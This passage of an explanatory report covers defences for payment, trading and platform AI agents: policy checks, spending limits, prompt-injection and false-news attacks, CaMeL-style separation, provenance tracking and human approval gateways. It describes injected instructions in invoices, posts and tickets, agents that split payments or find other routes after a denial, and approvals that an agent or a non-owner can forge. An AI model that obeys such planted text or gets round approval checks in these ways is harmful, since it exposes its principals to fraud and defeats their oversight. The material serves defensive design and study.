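For a simple limit, the proof also adds little, because proving that 4,900 is no more than 5,000 gives the same answer as comparing the two numbers. Proofs are more useful before deployment, when they can cover every action an agent might propose. Tether uses Lean this way. Sistla and colleagues proved, for example, that a denial always overrides a permission and that rule order makes no difference. At run time, Tether only evaluates the rules.

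Rashie identifies the translation into Lean as the design's main vulnerability. If Aristotle mistranslates a restricted action as a permitted one, the checker will accept a valid proof and the forbidden order will go out.

### Who checks that the rule matches the law

Every system described here enforces its policy as written, which may differ from what the writer intended. OAP's sample refund rules accept any number as the amount and deny only amounts above the cap, so a refund of minus 100 dollars would pass. Formal verification doesn't catch this kind of error because it only checks a program against its specification. In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) describes a specification that passes verification even though a program that always returns zero would satisfy it.

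One way to look for such errors is to translate the formal rule back into English and compare it with the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested a version of this on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. A language model translated each rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. They matched for only 45 to 67 per cent of the rules at the first attempt, depending on the model and the legal code, and for 79 to 95 per cent after automatic repair.

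Matching rules can still be wrong, because a model can drop the same condition twice. A separate language model flagged about 16 per cent of the matching rules as changed in meaning, although Amrollahi and colleagues consider it a noisy judge. The rules that repair did not fix had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on another value, all of which are common in financial regulation. The researchers also treated each rule as self-contained, although statutes often refer to one another. They advise against using the output in safety-critical systems without review by a qualified expert.

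Company access rules are shorter than statutes, and errors in them may be easier to find. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a back-translation check found 94.6 per cent of 650 errors that researchers had planted, such as a rule covering a whole patient record when the original sentence named something narrower. The check missed about 35, and the errors a translator makes naturally may be harder to spot than planted ones.

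In practice, a person has to sign off the rules, and one person may not be enough, because a compliance officer who knows the law may not read Datalog and an engineer who reads Datalog usually doesn't know what the law requires. Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement behind it. They also suggest running the rules on the example cases that many organisations already keep with their policies. For a payment cap, these should include amounts just below, exactly at and just above the limit, and a negative amount.

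Some legal duties have no exact translation. Rashie claims that the Lean design satisfies the US Market Access Rule for brokers, but that rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk. A broker that can prove an order is under a limit still has to persuade its regulator that the limit was reasonable.

### Limits that add up

Suppose the billing agent may send up to $5,000 per transfer and $25,000 a day, the figures in OAP's sample passport. Five transfers of $4,900 in one day total $24,500 and pass. A sixth would bring the total to $29,400, so the check denies it.

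To apply the daily limit, the check needs a record of earlier transfers. OAP 1.0 evaluates each call separately, so it cannot enforce the daily cap in its own sample passport unless other software supplies the running total. A draft of version 1.1 adds totals over a sliding window. PCAS can count past events, but Palumbo and colleagues concede that limits over a period of time need error-prone manual bookkeeping. *TraceGrant* (2026) ties each authorisation to a remaining budget that shrinks as the task proceeds.

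The company also has to decide what counts as a day. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can send 24,500 dollars at 11:55 p.m. and the same again at 12:05 a.m. A window covering the previous 24 hours prevents this. The OAP draft keeps a separate total for each agent, so ten payment agents could each spend the full budget. A single total for the bank account limits their combined transfers.

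Even when the running total is correct, a check against it can fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has already sent four transfers totaling 19,600 dollars and requests two more of 4,900 dollars each at the same moment. If the software updates the total only after payment, both checks use the old figure, and both transfers could be approved even if together they exceed the limit.

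| Step | Check first, update after payment | Reserve the amount during the check |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Reads 19,600 and passes | Raises the total to 24,500 and passes |
| Second request | Also reads 19,600 and passes | Would raise the total to 29,400, so the check denies it |
| Sent that day | 29,400 dollars | 24,500 dollars |

To reserve the amount, the software has to test the limit and raise the total in one step that nothing can interrupt. A database can do this with a single command:

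`UPDATE budget SET used = used + 4900 WHERE account = 'main' AND used + 4900 <= 25000`

The database lets only one such command change the row at a time. It therefore tests the second command's condition against the new total. The condition no longer holds, so the command changes nothing, and the policy check treats that as a denial.

If the bank rejects the payment, the software returns the 4,900 dollars to the budget. If the bank's reply never arrives, the software should keep the reservation until someone finds out what happened, because the money may already have left. A payment waiting for a person's approval also needs a reservation. Otherwise the agent could queue ten payments that each fit the budget on their own, and approving them all would exceed it.

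### Wrong actions inside every limit

A call can comply with every rule and still be wrong if the check's inputs don't include the fact that makes it wrong. A payment of 4,900 dollars to an approved supplier can be for goods that never arrived, or for an invoice the company paid last week under another number. The trading agent can buy a permitted quantity of the wrong company's shares. The platform agent can resize the correct database ten minutes before the busiest hour of the year.

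Companies can add some of these facts. A rule that matches each payment to a purchase order and a delivery record would catch the missing goods, and probably the second invoice too. But some harmful actions will always look like ordinary work. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks of this kind because, they say, no formal rule could prevent them without also blocking useful actions.

A company should base its limits on the loss it can bear. If it sets the daily cap at $25,000 because its busiest day needs that much, a misled agent can lose $25,000 every day until someone notices. A cap of $8,000 might cover most days, and a person could review anything above it.

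## Keeping untrusted text from steering authorised actions

A policy check tests the call an agent proposes, but someone outside the company may have written the text that led the agent to propose it. A language model receives its principal's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from material to work on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls a prompt injection direct when the user supplies the instruction and indirect when an outsider plants it in a web page, email or document. Agents that work with other people's documents mostly face the indirect kind.

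### An invoice, a news post and a support ticket

Text that an agent reads for a task can include instructions to the agent. A billing agent might open a supplier's invoice that includes an instruction for whoever processes it to pay into a different account. A trading agent might read a post about a company that ends with an instruction for automated readers to sell. A platform agent might pick up a support ticket about a slow database that also includes a request to delete some old backups.

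The ticket is the hardest to handle, because tickets are supposed to contain requests. An invoice shouldn't contain instructions, so the billing agent could in principle ignore any it finds, but the platform agent can't ignore the requests in a ticket without ignoring the customer.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared attack success rates across tasks that leave different decisions to outside text. "Pay the bill in this file" names the action but leaves the payee and amount to the file. "Do everything on my to-do list" leaves the action to the list as well. Against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and protected by a filter, attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the user had specified everything and in 54.2 per cent when the user had left the action open.

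Newer models resist prompt injection better, but some attacks still succeed. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites success rates of 10.7 to 29.6 per cent for indirect injection against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a group of cooperating attack agents found injections that worked on frontier models.

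### False information contains no instruction

An outsider can also mislead an agent without giving it any orders. If a post falsely reports that regulators are investigating a company, a trading agent that sells the shares is following its principal's instruction to trade on the news. A filter that looks for instructions will miss the post because it contains none. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, point out that a fabricated report and a genuine one can have the same wording, so no filter that reads only the text can tell them apart. Such a filter also can't tell whether the account number on an invoice is correct.

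Researchers tested a simple trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini over roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision in 62 per cent of cases, and injected instructions did so in 14 per cent (16 per cent if we exclude the quarter of injection tests that tried to misuse tools the agent didn't have). The agent seemed to respond to how authoritative a report looked. One false claim always worked until the researchers removed its apparent source, after which it never did. Stripping signs of authority from the feed would be a poor defence, though, because genuine news has them too.

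Using a stronger model helped only partly. The five strongest attacks changed GPT-5's decision in 45 per cent of cases and GPT-4o's in 44 per cent.

The gap between false news and injection may be specific to that agent. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a system in which GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini act as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, passing reports to one another. The tests covered Bitcoin and four technology shares over 61 trading days in early 2026. When a tenth of the news articles were false, the system switched to the attacker's choice on 19 to 22 per cent of the days when it would otherwise have decided differently. Instructions planted in a tenth of the social media posts succeeded on 24 to 30 per cent of such days, but the difference between the two attacks was not statistically significant. Na and colleagues counted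 only switches to the attacker's chosen action, whereas Wang and Saxena counted any change.

### How much money the attacks cost

An attack can change a trading system's decisions without losing it money. Na and colleagues found that an attacker who could write into the risk manager's input changed 97 per cent of decisions, yet the median successful attack left the final capital unchanged. Sustained attacks cost more. One version of the system, which decided by majority vote, beat a simple buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points without an attack, but by only 0.3 points with false news in its feed.

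*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 5,000 dollars to trade Nasdaq-100 shares over one month. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6 per cent with genuine news, 7.8 per cent with no news and 5.3 per cent with fake news. Yan and colleagues conclude that an agent with fixed stages of analysis is less sensitive to fake news, but they report no run of that agent with genuine news for comparison. Their test of "prompt injection" rewrote the agent's own instructions, which requires access to the system, so it provides little evidence about the danger from documents.

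False account data did the most damage in *TradeTrap*. The fixed-stage agent kept receiving a report that it still held a share, so it sold the share repeatedly and lost 61 per cent. The other agent received a report that it held nothing, so it kept buying and ended the month with a higher return than before the attack. It had taken on more risk in a rising market, which shows that one month's profit can be a misleading measure of harm.

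*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviews 15 published designs, none of which both records where news came from and checks it against a second source. Wang and Saxena then gave three models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced report of an investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like any one of these models, the false headline caused a crash in every run.

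None of the four studies traded real money, and each market left something out:

| Study | Market | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Replay of one month of share prices | Fees, and the effect of the agent's orders on prices |
| Na and colleagues | Replay of daily closing prices over three months | Fees, the timing of trades, and less widely covered shares |
| Wang and Saxena, on false news | Single decisions, plus a two-month replay of six shares | The combined effect of many agents on prices |
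| Wang and Saxena, on published designs | Simulated hour of trading in one invented share | Other shares, and most of the variety among real traders |

Replays can show how often false text changes an agent's decision, but not whether many agents selling together would cause a crash, because prices in a replay follow their historical path whatever the agents do. The simulation can show a crash, but the size of that crash depends on assumptions about how quickly other traders start buying.

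### Filters and attackers who adapt

The simplest defence is a filter that removes or blocks text resembling an instruction before the agent reads it. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, four of them filters, first with a fixed set of attacks and then with an automated attacker. The attacker had six rounds to improve, with no information about the defence in use except whether each attempt had worked.

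A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on the GPT-4o-mini agent. Once the attacker adapted, 28.0 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent when the agent had no defence. Adaptation also raised the attack success rate against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent. PIGuard also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless text that they needed.

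Some filters interfere much less with the agent's work. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), PromptArmor reduced attack success from 17.5 to 7.5 per cent while the agent still completed 90 per cent of its tasks. The test cases came from a taxonomy of attacks, so they don't show how PromptArmor would do against someone who had studied it. A company can use a filter to catch crude attacks, but it should assume that a determined attacker will get through.

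### Extracting only typed fields

Software can discard all text except the few values a task needs, instead of trying to detect malicious text. For an invoice, these might be a number, an amount, a currency, a due date and an account number, each with a fixed format. A sentence telling the agent to pay someone else doesn't fit in a date field. Ordinary code has to enforce the formats, because a model instructed to return a date can still return a sentence. A free-text "remarks" field would allow such a sentence to reach the agent.

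With this approach, the agent loses any information that doesn't fit a field. If a supplier notes that half the order will arrive next month, the agent won't see the note and may pay for the whole order. The loss is greater with support tickets, because a category and a server name are a poor substitute for the customer's description of the fault.

Typed fields also don't catch false values. A fraudster's account number has the same format as the supplier's, and a false report of an investigation can supply a valid company, event and date.

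### Separating planning from reading

A model that never reads the invoice can't follow instructions in it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it combines an earlier proposal by Willison, which splits the agent into two models, with a record of where each value came from. For a supplier payment, it would work like this:

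1. A planning model sees the finance manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program.
2. A separate reading model extracts values from the invoice. It has no tools, so an instruction that fools it cannot make it pay anyone.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its origin.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter tests the tagged values against written rules.

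The program might look like this:

```
invoice  = read_file("invoice-2291.pdf")
amount   = reader(invoice, "total due", type=number)
supplier = get_supplier("S-204")
pay(account=supplier.account, amount=amount)
```

The planner wrote all four lines before anything opened the invoice, so no text in the invoice can add a fifth. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection under this design can still make the reader's answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Here, text in the invoice could make the reader return an inflated amount. If the program had contained an "if", the invoice could also have influenced which branch ran.

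Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent hands tasks to others, using 949 attack cases on each of five models. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent, with most of the improvement coming from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases on GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the benchmark's attacks, which were fixed in advance.

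The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. Suppose the billing agent summarises an invoice and puts the summary in its request to a payment agent. The payment agent's planner treats that request as coming from its user, so an instruction carried over from the invoice now looks trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded.

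CaMeL has drawbacks in ordinary use. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL allowed 2.5 per cent of attacks, but the agent completed 27.5 per cent of its tasks. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to handle results it hasn't seen. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters.

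CaMeL held up much better than the filters when attackers adapted. Rewording an injection doesn't help attackers, because CaMeL doesn't depend on recognising one. Ma and colleagues rated it the most effective of their ten defences overall, although it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

The support ticket remains a problem because nobody can write a plan for a request they haven't read. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that committing to a plan in advance gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. As a compromise, a company could write a few plans itself, such as restarting a server or adding storage, and use the ticket only to choose among them. A malicious ticket could then trigger an unnecessary restart, but it couldn't delete a backup. Models can also ask before acting. In the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification, which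 stopped attacks that relied on immediate execution.

### Tracking where each parameter came from

Software can also record where values come from without separating the planner from the reader. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) links every parameter of a tool call to the user's request or to the earlier tool call that supplied it. If it can't identify a source, it treats the value as hostile. ROPE, a similar system, accepts a sensitive parameter only if its value traces back to the user.

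In tests by Ma and colleagues, ROPE lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Attacks succeeded at most 11 per cent of the time for every type of task, even when the attacker adapted. Several of these researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. Stricter origin rules can lower task completion far more, as Palumbo and colleagues found when they tested one in PCAS.

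Untrusted text is hard to track because models rarely copy it unchanged. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that conventional tracking follows values through a computer's memory, while an agent may summarise or translate an attacker's text, or let it influence the choice of the next tool without copying a word. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, reconstructs these connections after a run, which helps an investigation but doesn't stop a payment. CaMeL more crudely marks everything derived from an untrusted document as untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of this design in which an email address that the reader extracts from a message stays marked as untrusted when it becomes the recipient of a reply.

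### A new account number on an invoice

The billing agent could hardly pay an invoice if every parameter had to come from the user, so the company has to decide which sources it will accept for each parameter.

Suppose invoice 2291 from supplier S-204 asks for 1,840 euros and gives an account ending in 7731, while the supplier file lists one ending in 0452. The company might set these rules:

| Parameter of the payment | Accepted origin | What the invoice can do |
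|---|---|---|
| Payee's account | Supplier file | Trigger a comparison with the file |
| Amount | Purchase order | Confirm the amount or put the payment on hold |
| Payment reference | Invoice | Fill in the field |

The agent is allowed to copy the number ending in 7731 into a form that requests a change of bank details, because filling in the form moves no money. If the agent tries to use the number in the payment call, the interpreter blocks the call because the number came from the invoice, even though its format is valid and the supplier is approved.

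The same rule has to protect the supplier file. Otherwise the agent could save the new account number there and treat it as trusted when making the next payment. An employee calls the supplier on a telephone number that was on file before the invoice arrived, and updates the file only if the supplier confirms the change. This also blocks the usual form of payment-redirection fraud, whether or not the invoice contains an instruction to the agent. However, a supplier that has changed banks will be paid late.

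### Confirming facts through an independent source

The telephone call works because the person who wrote the invoice doesn't control the call. A trading agent could similarly wait for a second source before acting on news. In the simulated market with 400 agents, this rule reduced the price fall after the false headline from about 9.6 to 0.1 per cent. That result was close to guaranteed, because Wang and Saxena assumed that no second source carried the headline. When they let the check fail for half of the agents, the market crashed in 88 per cent of runs.

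Checking a report against a second outlet can fail when one outlet has copied the other. Reports from trusted sources can also be false. In 2000, a wire service distributed a false press release that cost the company Emulex 2.2 billion dollars of market value. In 2013, the Associated Press's hacked account posted a false report of explosions at the White House.

Several agents reading the same feed are not independent sources, although using several sometimes helps. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, 75 per cent of attacks changed the decision of a single model call. The rate fell to 9 per cent when three analysts reported to an aggregator that advised the trader, but was 74 per cent when the three debated instead, because they persuaded one another to agree. Na and colleagues got less encouraging results from a similar design using the two GPT-4.1 models, where false news produced the purchase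 the attacker wanted on 23.6 per cent of the relevant days. With majority voting, the success rate of false news was 0.7 per cent when the attacker wanted a sale but 44.2 per cent when the attacker wanted a purchase. The other analysts often already favoured buying, so one misled vote was enough to complete a majority.

A genuine scoop has only one source at first, so a trading agent that waits for confirmation will often buy after the price has risen. Wang and Saxena propose checking across separate feeds but haven't tested this with real news, so nobody yet knows how many good trades it would prevent. The platform agent can often confirm a claim with almost no delay. If a ticket says that a database has run out of storage, the agent can check the storage figure in the company's own monitoring system.

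## Human approval and separation of duties

A payment can satisfy every rule, take each value from an accepted source and still be wrong. Banks have long guarded against this by having one employee enter a large payment and another release it. This two-person rule is a form of separation of duties, which means that no single actor may both start and approve a sensitive action. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake has to get past two people. (Citigroup's $81 trillion credit did get past two.)

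Software companies apply the same rule to releases. SLSA's *Source*, a set of requirements for protecting code from tampering, requires at level 4 that two trusted people review every change to a protected branch, such as the version that goes to customers. NIST calls its version of the rule dual authorisation. Its guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and to weigh the risk of delay where safety depends on an immediate response.

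### An approver the agent cannot replace

If a finance manager tells the billing agent to pay an invoice and then approves the payment herself, nobody else has checked the decision. GitHub, which hosts software projects, prevents this with its coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a user's approval of changes Copilot made for them doesn't count toward the required number of approvals, so someone else has to approve. There was also no two-person sign-off in the incident at Amazon, where an agent inherited its operator's permissions.

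The agent must also be unable to produce the approval itself. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and it covers exactly the action that runs. A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails the first condition, because anyone who can write there can give it. In a red-team study they cite, an agent double-checked before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the non-owner who had requested it.

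Instructing a model to wait for approval is no substitute for enforcing that requirement. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three models this instruction, and they permitted 78.1 per cent of dangerous operations. One model treated a request to run a command as approval to run it.

### Tying an approval to one exact action

Suppose the manager approves a payment of 1,840 euros to supplier S-204. If the system records only that she approved "the supplier payment", the amount or account can change before the payment runs. European rules already address this for people who pay online. Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the payer must see the amount and payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both, a requirement called dynamic linking.

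Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that extends the idea to every parameter of a tool call. It runs on a separate machine from the agent, and an approval takes four steps:

1. The gateway puts the call into a standard form that includes every parameter and an expiry time. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
2. It shows those details on the approver's phone. The agent's own explanation stays folded away under a label that marks it as untrusted.
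3. The approver accepts, and the phone signs the hash with a key that the agent cannot reach.
4. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs its stored copy of the call. If the agent sends different parameters, the hashes don't match and nothing runs.

In the researchers' simulations, a compromised agent could always change the parameters when the approval covered only the session, but could never do so when the gateway was used. Kodathala and colleagues could measure how approvals were bound to actions in eight agent runtimes, and four of them let something change between approval and execution.

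The approval also has to cover the contents of any file that will run. If an engineer approves `cleanup.sh`, the platform agent could then rewrite the script and keep its name. Jing found a similar flaw in an early version of his own design, which checked only the description of an action. Another version blocked 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse old approvals, and blocked all of them when each approval was limited to a single use.

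An expiry time on approvals guards against circumstances changing while the call's parameters stay the same. Buying 12 shares at the market price may be sensible at 10 a.m. but a mistake after the company reports a loss at noon. If the expiry time is short, however, an approver who was in a meeting will get the same request again.

### What the approver sees

Even exact parameters may not reveal what an action does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient in the request all look right.

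They had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
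| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The gain from the last row is uncertain, because the adjusted results are also compatible with no difference between the last two screens. Even with the best screen, the volunteers let through almost a quarter of the violations. Reviewers at work see far fewer bad requests than the volunteers did, and would probably be less alert to them.

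*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, like those at the top of the table.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Reviewers who see many prompts stop reading them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic used the result to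 argue for its automated alternative.

Some users stop reviewing actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions with the same agent start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

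Even a reviewer who isn't tired may defer to the machine. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight names this tendency, automation bias, as a risk. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry allowed or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks, and participants approved 40 per cent of these. Another 44 people decided only on ten actions that a model had referred to them, including the same seven, and approved 46 per cent. The referral apparently didn't make them stricter. Some participants may have liked the suggestions, though, such as a 25-dollar airport lounge pass.

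### The warnings Citigroup's trader dismissed

A person failed as an approver in much the same way in Citigroup's trading error of May 2022, which involved no language model. The trader entered 58 million as a quantity instead of a dollar value, then checked the order. The field the trader looked at should have shown the order's value, but a price feed was down and the system substituted a price of minus 1. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which the trader took for the intended $58 million. The FCA found that other fields on the screen showed the correct total of $444 billion.

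The pop-up with 711 warnings then appeared. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's other financial regulator, counted 65 of them as hard blocks in its own notice of May 2024. The trader could dismiss all the others with one button. One of these dismissible warnings was supposed to flag any basket above $100 million, but without the price feed it showed only that the total could not be found. The hard blocks stopped 58 of the 349 orders. A last pop-up, much like a trade preview, correctly showed that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

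London's hard limits applied to each order in a basket. The value limit was $2 billion, so 349 orders could have reached almost $700 billion without triggering it. The New York desk had a $4 billion limit on a whole basket, which London lacked. That limit is nearly 70 times what the London trader meant to sell and less than a hundredth of what the trader entered. Citigroup added the same limit in London 11 days later and cut the limit per order to $250 million. The two regulators' fines totalled £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

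Hard limits also need regular review. Another of the firm's controls paused sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reconsidered it until after the error. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

### Whether a second model can approve

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer built on a language model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer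 identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

A reviewer's decisions depend heavily on where their information comes from. When Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models as approvers, the models refused 30 per cent of harmful requests after reading the agent's description, and 98 per cent after reading the gateway's. With the gateway's description, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

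A second model counts as independent only if it has its own credentials and takes no instructions from the first. Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". The two models must also make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 17 per cent of bad actions, both will miss only 2.9 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 17 per cent if they miss the same ones.

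Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that errors became more alike as models grew more capable. Choosing a different type of model may not help much, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge were wrong in the same places. These studies covered tasks such as answering questions and grading, so the overlap could differ for payments or database changes.

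A second model is therefore a useful filter and may well do better than a tired person, but it is a weak replacement for an attentive one. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that companies can already choose to count Copilot's approval toward the required number. A company that requires only one approval could then release code that no second person has read. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

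### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself if

d × p × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, and c the cost of one review. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5 per cent of payments are wrong, reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, and a review costs 12 dollars. Reviewing a payment then saves money on average when the possible loss exceeds 12 ÷ (0.6 × 0.005), or 4,000 dollars. If tired reviewers catch only 20 per cent, the threshold rises to 12,000 dollars. A company would have to estimate its own figures, which it could do by occasionally planting a wrong payment among the requests, as Anthropic did with commands.

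The loss, L, can differ from the amount on the invoice. If the bank could recover 7,000 dollars of a mistaken 10,000-dollar payment, L is 3,000 dollars and the review costs more than it would be expected to save. For a deleted database, L is the value of the data. The chance of error also varies. If 5 per cent of payments to new suppliers were wrong, reviewing them would be worthwhile from 400 dollars upward. The cost of a review should include delays and legitimate payments that the reviewer refuses.

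The share of errors that reviewers catch also depends on how many payments they review. Lowering the threshold from 4,000 to 1,000 dollars might add so many prompts that reviewers catch 20 per cent of errors instead of 60. The company would then pay for many reviews that aren't worth their cost and catch fewer errors in the large payments it was already checking.

### Large actions in small pieces

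If the review threshold is 4,000 dollars, splitting a 12,000-dollar payment into four payments of 3,000 dollars avoids review. This can happen without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after someone denies a request, and splitting the payment is an obvious one.

People also split orders to fit a limit, often for good reasons. In May 2018, Citigroup's London brokerage had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to transfer a client's holding. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a limit of 20 million euros per order, so staff split it in two. The first half of the purchase went through, but the second and the matching sale missed the close. The PRA reported that the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and that the firm lost $2.7 million.

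The running total that enforces a spending limit can also trigger reviews. By default, Kodathala's gateway requires new approval once a user's agents exceed five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, not counting read-only actions. An agent that stayed just within these thresholds all day could still spend 28,800 dollars, so the reviews don't replace a daily limit.

### Approving a plan or a budget instead

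In the volunteer study, the median review time with the best screen was 33 seconds. At that rate, a reviewer would need 55 minutes to approve a hundred trades, which the trading agent can send in a few minutes. This is the practical case against approving every action, and the evidence on fatigue suggests that the later reviews would be of little use. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gives a similar reason for letting administrators drop one human approval: waiting for it slowed testing of the agent's work.

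Instead of approving each action, a person can approve a plan or a budget once. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 per cent of its plans and 3 per cent of its individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. European payment rules already allow one authentication for a batch of payments if it is specific to the total amount and the payees, according to a Q&A published by the European Banking Authority (EBA).

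Broader approvals can also permit too much. In Yan's study, a third group of 35 people set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their rules and later decisions blocked 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60 per cent for people who judged every action. They could have allowed or banned each category outright, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time overall. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, letting a careless approver also tick "allow similar" raised the success rate of attempts to reach a new recipient from 30 to 70 per cent, because one hasty click covered later actions too.

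A budget is safer if it leaves the agent little to decide. For the month-end run, the manager could approve payments to 40 named suppliers, with a maximum for each and a total of 31,000 euros, valid until six that evening. A payment to any other supplier would need its own approval. The trading agent could have a daily budget and a list of permitted shares, with hard limits set at the broker as a backstop. The platform agent should rarely need to delete a production database, so an engineer can still approve each deletion separately.

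## Orders sent to securities markets

An order from a trading agent has to pass the limits set by the agent's owner, then those set by the broker and the exchange. US and EU law prescribe many of the broker and exchange limits.

### From the agent to the exchange

Take the trading agent's earlier mistake, in which it orders 500 shares for 20,000 dollars instead of 500 dollars' worth. The account holds 10,000 dollars, and the order could stop at any of these points:

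1. The customer's own policy check, if she has one, compares the order with her rules. A cap of 1,000 dollars per order would block it.
2. If approvals are switched on, she sees the order and can reject it.
3. Her broker authenticates the agent, confirms that it may trade in this account and compares the cost with the money available. A broker that doesn't lend refuses the order here.
4. The broker with access to the exchange tests the price and size, looks for duplicates and checks the totals for the customer and the firm. An order for 20,000 dollars is probably too ordinary to fail a size test.
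5. The exchange applies its own limits, like the one that rejected Citigroup's oversized purchase in 2018.
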